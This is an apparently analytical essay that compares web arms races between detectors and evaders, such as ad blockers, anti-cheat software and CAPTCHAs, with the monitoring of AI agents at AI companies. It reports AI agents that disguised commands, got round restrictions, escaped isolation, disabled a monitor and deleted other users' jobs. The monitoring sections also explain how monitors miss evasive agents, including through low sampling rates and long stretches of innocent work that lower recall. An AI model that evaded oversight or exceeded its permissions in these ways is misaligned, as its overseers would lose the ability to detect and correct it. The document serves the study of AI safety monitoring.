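# What detector-evader arms races on the web teach about monitoring AI agents

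## Detectors, evaders and four contests on the web

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A company that runs agents can use a second program, called a monitor, to read the record of what they did and flag misconduct. This protects the company only while the monitor can catch whatever misconduct the agents are capable of. There is little direct evidence on whether monitors can stay ahead of agents that are able to evade them, because capable agents are so new, but there is plenty of indirect evidence. Ad blockers, CAPTCHAs, bot detection and anti-cheat software have long been in contests with people and programs that try to get past them, in the case of CAPTCHAs since about 2000, and researchers have measured much of what happened.

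A detector is software or a group of people that tries to tell forbidden behaviour from permitted behaviour, as a spam filter does with email. An evader is a person, program or AI model that tries to do the forbidden thing undetected, such as a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. "Forbidden" here means only that whoever runs the detector forbids it, so the evaders below include ordinary readers who dislike pop-ups as well as criminals.

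### The four contests

An ad blocker is a browser extension that removes advertisements from web pages. Readers install ad blockers for a more pleasant browsing experience, for privacy and, more recently, for protection against malicious software, according to *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues, 2016). Publishers depend on advertising revenue. To a first approximation, a publisher wants people to see the content if and only if they see the ads, according to *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017). The ad blocker is the detector, since it has to tell ads from everything else on the page, and a publisher who disguises ads is the evader.

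Ad blocking also involves a second contest, in which the publisher detects and the ad blocker evades. Many publishers add a script to their pages that checks whether the visitor is running an ad blocker, and then ask the visitor to switch it off or refuse to show the article. Both contests run at once in the same browser, so a claim that ad blockers are winning may be true of only one of them. The two sides also share some interests, and not every ad blocker tries to hide. Scientific American's *Where Will the Ad versus Ad Blocker Arms Race End?* (2018) reported that eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, lets websites see that its product is running, and that by the company's count about 90 percent of its users do not block all ads.

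In online games, the game company is the detector and the cheating player is the evader, usually with a paid supplier. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main kinds of cheat in the shooter games it studies: one shows the player things the game hides, such as opponents behind walls, and the other aims for the player. The player wants an advantage, the supplier wants a monthly subscription, and the company wants its honest customers to keep playing. This contest differs from the others because the evader controls the machine. A cheating player, as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* (2024) points out, will help the attack succeed, whereas a person whose computer has a virus wants it gone.

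A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The website that displays it is the detector, and the evader is anyone who uses programs to open accounts, post spam or buy up tickets. The website also wants human visitors to get through without much annoyance, which limits how hard the puzzle can be. The inventors thought the puzzle would be useful either way, because it would distinguish people from machines until somebody wrote a program that solved it, and that program would be an advance in artificial intelligence.

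Bot detection has the same purpose but doesn't use a puzzle. A website, or a security firm it hires, examines each visitor's browser and behavior to try to identify the automated ones. Advertising fraud is one reason to evade this detection. Advertisers want to pay only for human visitors, so fraudsters run software that simulates a person browsing pages and clicking on ads, and they collect money for an audience that does not exist. Storey and colleagues noticed that one such tool, Methbot, seemed to use techniques similar to those they had built to hide an ad blocker from publishers. They found this worrying, and reasonably so, because concealment methods developed for readers may work just as well for fraudsters.

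### Adaptation, errors and privilege

An adaptive evader changes its behaviour in response to the particular detector it faces. For example, an adaptive spammer tests messages on a filter and sends those that pass, rather than sending everyone the same message. Evaders can adapt even when the stakes are low. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a small hobbyist forum where spam does little harm, yet spammers adapt to every detection method within weeks. It also summarises Biggio and Roli's review of a decade of research on attacks against machine learning, which describes a "reactive arms race" in which each deployed model creates pressure to get round it and each patch sends the attackers somewhere else. A detector's results against evaders who are not trying to adapt are therefore a poor guide to its results against those who are.

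From here on, "monitor" means a detector that reads the record of an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags misconduct. For example, a second AI model might read every command a coding agent issued and alert an engineer if the agent deleted a test it was told to keep.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of misconduct that it flags. If agents misbehave in 100 sessions and the monitor flags 80 of them, recall is 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, so 50 false alarms over 10,000 honest sessions make a rate of 0.5 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a useless monitor that flagged every session would have perfect recall.

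Privilege level is how much of a computer a program may see and change. Collins and colleagues describe the two Windows levels that matter here. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs the right permissions to read another's. Drivers and the core of the operating system run in kernel mode, with far fewer restrictions. An anti-cheat program in the kernel can inspect a cheat in user mode, but the cheat cannot inspect it.

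### Four meanings of "winning"

People who disagree about whether detectors win these contests are often measuring different things. Some look at whether evasion exists at all, and others at how much it costs. Anti-cheat software has failed by the first standard, since Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game they examined. But the same study found that cheats cost more for games with stronger protection, so the defenders do much better when judged on cost. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) similarly concludes that strong defences make cheating more expensive and inconvenient but do not eradicate it.

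A third measure is how common evasion is, which can give a different result from the other two. A cheat may be on sale to anyone but so expensive that few players in a match use it, and most players would be satisfied with that.

The last measure is how long each method of evasion or detection keeps working. Manuel Blum, who helped develop the first CAPTCHAs, expected reCAPTCHA, a version that used visitors' answers to transcribe old print, to work for a limited time. "We'll get a few good years out of reCAPTCHAs," he told *Scientific American* for its article *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted*. *AI Cyber League*, by the security community AI Village, splits duration into the time attackers need to find a reliable way past a defence and the time defenders need to respond. It quotes Pedram Keyani, an early member of Facebook's site integrity team who now works at OpenAI,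 as saying that his team judged itself by how quickly it detected and responded. It also reports that mature teams spend most of their time finding out that someone has got through, so duration is an imperfect measure because it leaves out methods that nobody has noticed.

Which of the four matters depends on how much damage one success can do. AI Village's advice assumes that traffic is heavy and nearly all legitimate, and that a few abuses are tolerable. Where abuse would be catastrophic, it calls for a more expensive solution. An email provider can tolerate some spam, but a laboratory whose agent could copy out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model) has to worry about the first success. Evidence that evasion has become rare or costly would only partly reassure that laboratory.

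### Earlier comparisons of computer security with AI safety

Several groups have applied the history of computer security to AI, and they draw two different lessons from it. One is that the contest between attackers and defenders never ends, so defenders should organise themselves to keep adapting. The other is that defenders in such a contest have usually made a mistake earlier on.

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, belong mainly to the second camp. Their subject is safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests, and they liken it to a cat-and-mouse game. Somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals; the developer patches that jailbreak; somebody finds another. By their account one short phrase overrode the standing instructions of OpenAI's leading models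 for 22 months. They draw six lessons from security, and three of them bear closely on monitoring:

- A defender cannot stay ahead if a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence.
- Security that engineers add to a finished system tends to leave gaps.
- A malicious program can behave well under test and badly afterwards.

The other three concern the mixing of instructions with data, agents whose incentives differ from the common goal, and the need for mathematical guarantees where failure would be catastrophic. Their favourite precedent is memory corruption, a class of software bug that decades of patching failed to eliminate and that programmers can largely avoid by choosing a different programming language. They predict that attackers will keep winning until AI developers make a similar design change. The argument is persuasive about jailbreaks but applies less directly to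 monitoring, since most of its examples involve a hostile user typing prompts into a model. The rule about resources is also conditional, so it does not predict that defenders will lose where they make evasion expensive, as some game companies have.

Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) is even more pessimistic. Carlini, a security researcher, told an audience of alignment researchers about adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to see that make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. His field wrote about 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. In a demonstration, he changed one character in the test of a defence from a leading security conference, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent. He thinks language models will be harder to defend, because nobody can yet check quickly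 whether a defence for them works. He concedes that his field may have made its problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model. Someone who monitors agents doesn't have to give them that access, and can try to hide how the monitor works.

*Security Mindset* (2022), by a security tester with two decades of experience who writes as elspood, describes an everyday example. Elspood reported the same flaw to the same client year after year, because the client kept adding filters for the latest attack and never fixed the cause. Lists of known attacks don't cover new ones, but elspood would still compile them, because elspood thinks people often need many examples before they see the real fix.

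Malware analysis is the closest parallel to monitoring an AI agent. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm, and how malware writers responded with programs that detect sandboxes and stay inactive in them. Analysts made the sandboxes more realistic, malware got better at detecting them, and after decades the balance is still "perpetually contested". They expect tool-using agents to acquire the same ability to tell a test from real use, and they advise evaluators to test under several different set-ups, report the worst result and repeat the audits unpredictably after deployment. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) also treats the race as ongoing, and borrows layered defence and continual updating from cybersecurity.

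*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, argues that engineers should treat the model inside an agent as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program, and enforce the rules outside the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also argues that hardening one component is rarely sufficient. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that several old defences, including sandboxing, are ready for use in agents now.

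Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning resembles computer security no more than most fields do, because a training process faces no comparable adversary, and he thinks raising children is the better analogy. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, by contrast, likens the strain of facing an intelligent codebreaker to that of designing a smarter-than-human system that does not become adversarial. Pope's argument is about how a model acquires its aims, so it offers little reassurance to someone who must monitor a model whose training may already have gone wrong.

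### When the model is the evader

The main objection to the comparison is that people build the evading tools on the web, whereas an AI model may itself be the evader, with no customer or supplier behind it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares it to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to treat models with access to sensitive systems as it treats cleared staff, and to monitor them continuously. They concede that misbehaviour in contrived tests need not carry over to real use. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, with some of their safeguards reduced, escaped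 their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The difference weakens some lessons from the web more than others, most clearly the one about prices. A cheat seller who must charge more loses customers, but an agent has no subscription to cancel, and evasion only makes it take extra steps or leave part of its task undone. Aonzo and colleagues' warning about tests still applies almost in full, because training, prompts or badly chosen rewards can make an agent behave differently under test than in use, whether or not it wants anything.

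The objection partly favours the defender, because an AI developer has the evader and can copy it, run it again on the same task, read its reasoning and retrain it. No game company can do that to a cheat seller. But the AI developer is worse placed to notice its own failures. Readers can usually see whether an ad got through, so the people who maintain an ad blocker find out when it fails. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that as models come to know more than their supervisors, people may be unable to judge whether an action was safe and correct, even with the full record in front of them.

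## How AI agents are monitored and how often the alarms are right

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some of the company's internal systems, read the code and documentation behind its safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the monitoring, but the March version is simple enough to follow in full. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives its main figures.

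### From the session to the reviewer

When an employee gives an agent a task, such as fixing a bug, OpenAI records the whole conversation: the standing instructions, the employee's requests, the agent's replies, each command it sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The record also includes the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Engineers call this complete record a trajectory.

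A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the trajectory within 30 minutes of the session ending. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the employee wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level. The top level is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which an agent follows a plan to achieve an aim it conceals. The misconduct OpenAI has found is more ordinary. Agents have disguised commands, used other copies of a model to get round a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

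The monitor escalates suspicious cases to two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. People see only these cases, a limit OpenAI defends partly on grounds of privacy. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several workarounds, some of them disguised, before settling on an approach within the rules. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

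Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke the agents to test the system. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about 200 a month, which a small team can read. No conversation outside these tests reached the highest severity level.

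OpenAI acknowledged several gaps. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, bypasses the monitor. With tens of millions of sessions, that could still be tens of thousands, and a custom set-up may lack other safeguards too. The monitor also reads each session only after it ends, when any damage has already happened. OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how much misconduct the monitor misses in real use.

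OpenAI has some indirect evidence on that last point. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. But GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a policy brief on how companies should report such results, argues that the comparison tells us little if employees notice only the obvious cases, which may be so. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

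Five months with no top-level alerts is hard to interpret without a figure for recall, and is reassuring only if we already have reason to think the monitor is good at catching scheming. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million sessions and raises no alarm about scheming. If it catches 90 percent of scheming, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than four sessions involved any. If it catches only 1 percent, the same result is compatible with about 300 such sessions.

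### From reading afterwards to stepping in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved from reading finished sessions towards interrupting live ones. The first reason was a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Many existing safeguards checked one action at a time, and this model sometimes reached a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false. When OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

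Leaving the decision to the user takes few resources, and the user usually knows best what the agent was supposed to do. But the user also wants the task finished, so they are a less independent judge than a security team.

The second reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation. The monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools. By August OpenAI required monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models above a certain capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out how the new system works:

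1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence as a whole.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
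4. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. The whole system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system again, by then with four automated layers before any human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Eight days earlier, Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026) had reported that the company's agents had switched off one of its internal monitors.

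### Anthropic's samples and Google's prototype

The most detailed figures from any company are in Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used two monitors, both built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covered all such output from the most common agent software. The other also read the material the agent was responding to, which made it more expensive to run, so it mostly read samples: 25 percent of the consequential tool calls from common agent software, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02 percent of everything. It also read whatever the first monitor had flagged.

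If an agent makes ten consequential tool calls and the monitor samples each independently with a 25 percent chance, it has a 94 percent chance of reading at least one. Because the monitor also reads the prompt, it sees much of what came before the sampled call. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the monitor has only an 18 percent chance of reading at least one step, even in a session with 100 steps.

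Anthropic's second report of the year covered February to July. By then, the newer Opus 4.8 had taken over the sampled monitoring at the same main rates, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. The blogger also describes an incident that monitoring missed. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

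Like OpenAI, Anthropic added a faster layer of monitoring after a summer in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The new layer is a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that offline monitoring, meaning review after the fact, now covered most other internal use of its leading models as agents. The company modified the classifier for use in training so that models would not learn to evade it.

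Google has published more about its plans than about its results. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, June 2026) describes a prototype that reviews coding agents' trajectories after the fact and escalates some to people. It classifies each flagged event using a list of threats based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The team analysed a million coding tasks and used what it learned to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, another Google agent. Google had also integrated monitoring into agents it used internally by July, according to Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026).

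Shah and Flynn propose timing reviews according to the possible harm. Low-risk, reversible actions can be reviewed after a delay, but a major cyberattack calls for a monitor that can block it. They measure coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall and time to response. These metrics are sensible, but none of them measures false alarms, so a monitor could do well on all three while flagging more harmless actions than its reviewers can handle.

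### Would one model report another?

OpenAI's monitor is a model much like the agents it watches. If such a model would scheme as an agent, it might also withhold alarms as a monitor. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same objection to Google's plan in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), warning that oversight fails entirely if the monitor is "protecting its peer".

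OpenAI's researchers accept that they need to watch for collusion and measure it. They argue that the strongest model is still the best main monitor for now, because most of the misconduct they see comes from agents that go too far in trying to finish a task. They also run several monitors over each trajectory, including some older models. An older model is less likely to share a newer model's faults, but it may also be worse at interpreting what the newer model is doing.

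Anthropic has looked for collusion directly. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had tampered with its scoring. They also set up scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing worrying. But Anthropic notes that the scenarios were few and probably not very realistic, and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

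I would put it this way if pressed for odds: nobody has them.

So far, these monitors have reported other models for ordinary misconduct, including incidents that no employee had noticed. There is little evidence about the case Song has in mind, where the monitor has a reason not to report misconduct. The classifiers that inspect internal activity help somewhat with this problem because they are too simple to have aims of their own.

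A monitor and an agent that were trained similarly could also fail together without colluding, because the same bad argument may mislead both. All three companies rely on reading the chain of thought, which helps only as long as it stays readable and reflects what the model is doing.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A monitor can classify nearly every session correctly and still be wrong in most of its alarms if the base rate of misconduct (its share of all cases examined) is low. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 1999 for intrusion detection software, which watches computer networks for break-ins. He argued that break-ins are so rare among recorded events that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

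What a reviewer wants to know is the precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misconduct. Bayes' rule gives it from the other three numbers:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The fraction divides the share of all sessions that are both bad and flagged by the share of all sessions that are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a monitor with 90 percent recall checks 10 million sessions, and 1 in every 100,000 involves misconduct. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate across the other 9,999,900. The last column assumes that a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm.

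| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 1,680 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 180 hours |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | about 32 hours |

With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a reviewer would read about 112 alarms for each real case, and reviewing all the alarms would take one person most of a year of full-time work. At 0.001 percent, nearly half the alarms would be real, and the work would take less than a week. Better recall would hardly help at the 0.1 percent rate, because catching all 100 bad sessions would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1 percent.

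The same monitor's alarms would almost always be right if misconduct were common. If a tenth of all cases were bad, 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would give a precision of 99 percent. A company therefore cannot test a monitor on transcripts that are half attacks and expect its alarms to be as reliable in daily use.

Real monitors flag far more than the illustration assumes, at least at the first stage. Anthropic's two monitors flagged 1.2 percent and 1 percent of the internal traffic they read. If serious misconduct is anywhere near as rare as 1 in 100,000, almost none of those flags point to it. It may well be that rare. Anthropic's monitoring found agents being dishonest about working around obstacles, or making this harder to notice, in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions (single outputs of the model), not counting any cases it missed.

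Precision also depends on what counts as misconduct. Most events that Google's prototype flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or went too far in pursuing the user's goal. An engineer trying to prevent accidental file deletion would count many of these as true alarms, while someone looking for sabotage would count nearly all of them as false. Accidents and sabotage have very different base rates, so a single figure for "misaligned behaviour" would mislead both readers.

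### What a second stage gains and loses

The usual remedy is to screen the alarms again before a person sees them. The second stage handles far fewer cases, so it can use more computing power on each. The base rate of misbehavior is also much higher at this stage, because the first stage has already removed most of the honest sessions.

Anthropic's second stage discards 95 percent of the flags from the monitor that reads both prompts and output. To test it, researchers added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and four were still flagged at the end. If we apply those figures to the first row of the table, about 10,090 alarms fall to about 505, of which 72 are real. Precision rises from 0.9 percent to 14 percent, and review takes about 84 hours instead of 1,680, but the whole system now catches 72 percent of the misconduct instead of 90 percent.

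Five transcripts are too few to establish how much the second stage loses, since four out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 percent to almost 100. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and had not run a similar test on alarms from its other monitor. GovAI's main complaint is that companies report how often the first monitor flags a simulated attack, when outsiders need to know how often such an attack reaches a person. GovAI also asks companies to report how often the reviewers then escalate it and how long the whole process takes.

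Filters can discard real incidents as well as simulated ones. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to favour the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. That priority was defensible, but the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted, and Anthropic would have liked to see them.

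A second stage also helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both stages flag a harmless but odd-looking command, the false alarm still gets through, and if both clear an agent because of its clever explanation, the second stage adds no protection against that agent. This is a reason to give later stages different evidence, as OpenAI does when it follows classifiers of internal activity with investigators that read the actions.

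### The people at the end

Anthropic's researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. At that pace, they would need ten weeks to review the 505 alarms in the illustration and would find about seven real cases a week. If a company monitored twice as many sessions, the same reviewers still could not review more alarms, so the filters would have to discard a larger share of them.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for flaws that reward cheating. In August it admitted that people had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. During a month-long freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its main training mix for various problems. If reviewers dismiss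 real problems when they are this common, it is hard to be confident in reviewers who see one real case in a hundred alarms. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI's rule that teams should pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes guards against this kind of error, because teams now stop the agent when they are in doubt. But it also makes every false alarm more disruptive. A company could tolerate one such alert a week but would probably abandon the rule at fifty a day.

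### Recall against an agent that knows the monitor

Recall also depends on the evader, although the calculations above treat it as a fixed property of the monitor. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor that reads prompts and output caught between 87 and 100 percent of misconduct in most collections of simulated attacks. On one of the harder collections, its recall fell from 87 to 63 percent when a very long stretch of innocent work came before the misconduct.

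A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitoring. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. When a model wrote the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor caught 14 out of 15, so knowing about a weakness did not yet mean that a model could use it.

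Anthropic concedes that its monitoring relies significantly on obscurity. It withholds details of known weaknesses from the public version of its report, partly to keep them out of future training data. It also argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and exploit these weaknesses without being told about them, and that it has no chance to practise against the monitor.

The company also argues that a misaligned agent would probably attack more than once. Suppose the agent attacks at random, with the same small probability at each of many opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is then at most about 37 percent. Otherwise, the agent either never attacks or attacks at least twice, and repeated attacks give the monitor more chances to catch it. A monitor that catches 70 percent of attacks would catch at least one of two attacks 91 percent of the time.

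This argument is good when the agent is clumsy and the company can undo the damage from the attempts the monitor misses. It is much weaker when the agent adapts, because the 91 percent is calculated on the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching the second attack does not depend on why it missed the first. An agent that has found a reliable way past the monitor can use it again.

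## Ad blocking and control of the machine

For most of their history, ad blockers have faced opponents who can find a reliable way around them and reuse it. Anyone can install a popular ad blocker, so a publisher can test its pages against one and publish whichever version gets the ads through.

Most ad blockers use a filter list, which is a public list of rules for which requests to block and which page elements to hide. A small group of volunteers maintains the best-known one, EasyList. Some of its rules match web addresses. When the browser is about to fetch a file from a listed address, the ad blocker cancels the request, so the ad never loads. Other rules match parts of the page, such as a box labeled "Ad3Right" in the page's code, and the ad blocker hides them. The ad blocker regularly downloads the latest list and applies all of it to every page.

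Storey and colleagues pointed out that filter lists and human readers use entirely different clues to recognise ads. A filter list checks the address an ad comes from, which readers never see. They notice a "Sponsored" label or a photograph of a car. A publisher can therefore get past a list easily by moving the ad to a new address, because the old rule stops working and readers notice no difference.

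In August 2016, Facebook made the code of its ads almost identical to that of ordinary posts. Adblock Plus had a new rule within days, and Facebook changed its code again. Adblock Plus still could not block ads in Facebook's main feed when Storey and colleagues wrote their paper the next year. By their account, the change contributed to a 22 percent rise in Facebook's desktop ad revenue, worth about $1 billion a year, even though desktop use was falling.

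Publishers look for ad blockers with scripts that may check whether a well-known ad has loaded, or include a decoy and see whether it disappears. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a history of four kinds of software that act for users, reports that 6 to 7 percent of high-traffic sites used such scripts early on. By 2018 the usual estimate was 30 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites, though different ways of counting may explain part of the rise.

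### Three small races

It is natural to expect this to escalate forever. Storey and colleagues disagreed, and modelled the contest as four states that a reader and a publisher can be in:

1. The reader sees the ads.
2. The ad blocker removes the ads and the publisher doesn't notice.
3. The publisher notices the ad blocker, and can refuse to show the article.
4. The ad blocker removes the ads and also disables the script that would have noticed it.

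The reader is winning in states 2 and 4, and the publisher in states 1 and 3. Only six moves lead from one state to another, and these form three pairs, each a separate race.

| Race | Publisher's move | Reader's move |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Disguise the ads | Install or improve an ad blocker |
| Between 2 and 3 | Detect the ad blocker | Hide the ad blocker |
| Between 3 and 4 | Disguise the detection script | Disable the detection script |

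Each race can go back and forth for a long time, but there is no fifth state, because extensions have more privilege than web pages. Browsers isolate extensions from web pages so that a malicious website cannot steal an extension's data. An extension can read and rewrite a page, but the page's scripts cannot do the same to the extension. The publisher therefore cannot switch off an ad blocker that starts disabling its detection scripts. It can only rewrite the scripts and hope that the ad blocker fails to recognise them.

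The same privilege helps an ad blocker hide. When a script checks the page, the extension can return the result it would get from an unmodified page. Storey and colleagues borrowed this idea from rootkits, malicious programs that control what an operating system reports about itself. Their prototype blocked the ads on 50 sites known to look for ad blockers, and none detected it. A second prototype disabled the detection scripts on the same sites, but the researchers had to write rules for each script by hand, and they found 40 different designs. They concluded that hiding was the more promising approach.

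The privilege argument has two limits. First, it only covers what happens inside the browser. The publisher's server is outside the extension's reach and receives the browser's requests for files, so it can detect an ad blocker that cancels requests, however well the blocker hides from the page. Second, the argument assumes that the reader controls the browser. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that a browser maker funded by advertising might not cooperate, and that some devices, especially phones, are locked down. They expected that enough browser makers would still allow ad blockers if users kept demanding them.

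### What the upkeep depends on

An ad blocker that works today still needs somebody to maintain it. Storey and colleagues compared tools by what makes this maintenance work increase as the web grows.

| Tool | Its upkeep grows with |
|---|---|
| Filter list | the number of websites and of advertising scripts |
| Visual detection of ads | the number of standard ad labels |
| Hiding from the page | the size of the browser's programming interface |
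| Disabling detection scripts | the number of different detection scripts |

EasyList shows how heavy the first of these burdens is. In 2015 its volunteers made about 8,000 edits, or 22 a day, adding some 21,600 rules and removing about 10,000. Twelve people had each made more than 1,000 edits over the life of the project. Gamba and colleagues cite research that found typical browsing never triggered about 90 percent of the rules that block requests, so much of the list is of little use to any one user. Updates can also lag behind publishers' changes.

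The comparison is about how the work grows and gives little indication of how much is needed at the start. To hide an ad blocker in Firefox, Storey and colleagues had to replace 40 of the browser's functions, and a browser maker can add or change functions at any time. They also considered running two copies of every page, one for the reader and one for the publisher's scripts, but did not build it. That approach would take an enormous amount of work at the start, though the amount would barely grow with the web.

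Visual detection seemed promising because the law in the United States and Europe requires ads to be recognisable as ads, and advertisers meet this requirement with a fairly small number of labels. A program that looks for these labels and ignores addresses and page code needs a new module only when the industry adopts a new label. The module for AdChoices, the most common label, took 28 lines of code on top of a shared library. It found 208 of 212 labelled ads on news sites and wrongly flagged three of 241 other frames. Another module found all 50 Facebook ads in its test, at a time when Adblock Plus could not block ads in the main feed.

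These results are excellent, but no publisher was yet trying to defeat the program, which highlighted ads without removing them. About a fifth of the ads in a separate sample of 173 had no label, so even a perfect label detector would have missed them.

### Fooling a detector that sees like a reader

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested how seven of the new visual detectors would perform if publishers tried to defeat them. The detectors ranged from simple image matching to neural networks that examine a screenshot of the whole page. Slight changes to ads, labels or the surrounding page that people would hardly notice fooled all seven, with success rates at or near 100 percent. Some changes made a detector miss an ad, and others made it remove something harmless, which lets a publisher detect that the visitor has an ad blocker.

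Publishers could evade visual detectors by exploiting slight differences between what the detectors processed and what readers saw. Storey and colleagues had expected such detectors to be hard to evade because a publisher cannot change what readers see without annoying them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that ad blockers work under nearly the worst conditions possible for this sort of detector. A publisher can download the ad blocker, study its classifier and test changes for as long as it likes, whereas the ad blocker must classify content almost instantly on an ordinary computer, without removing anything the reader wants.

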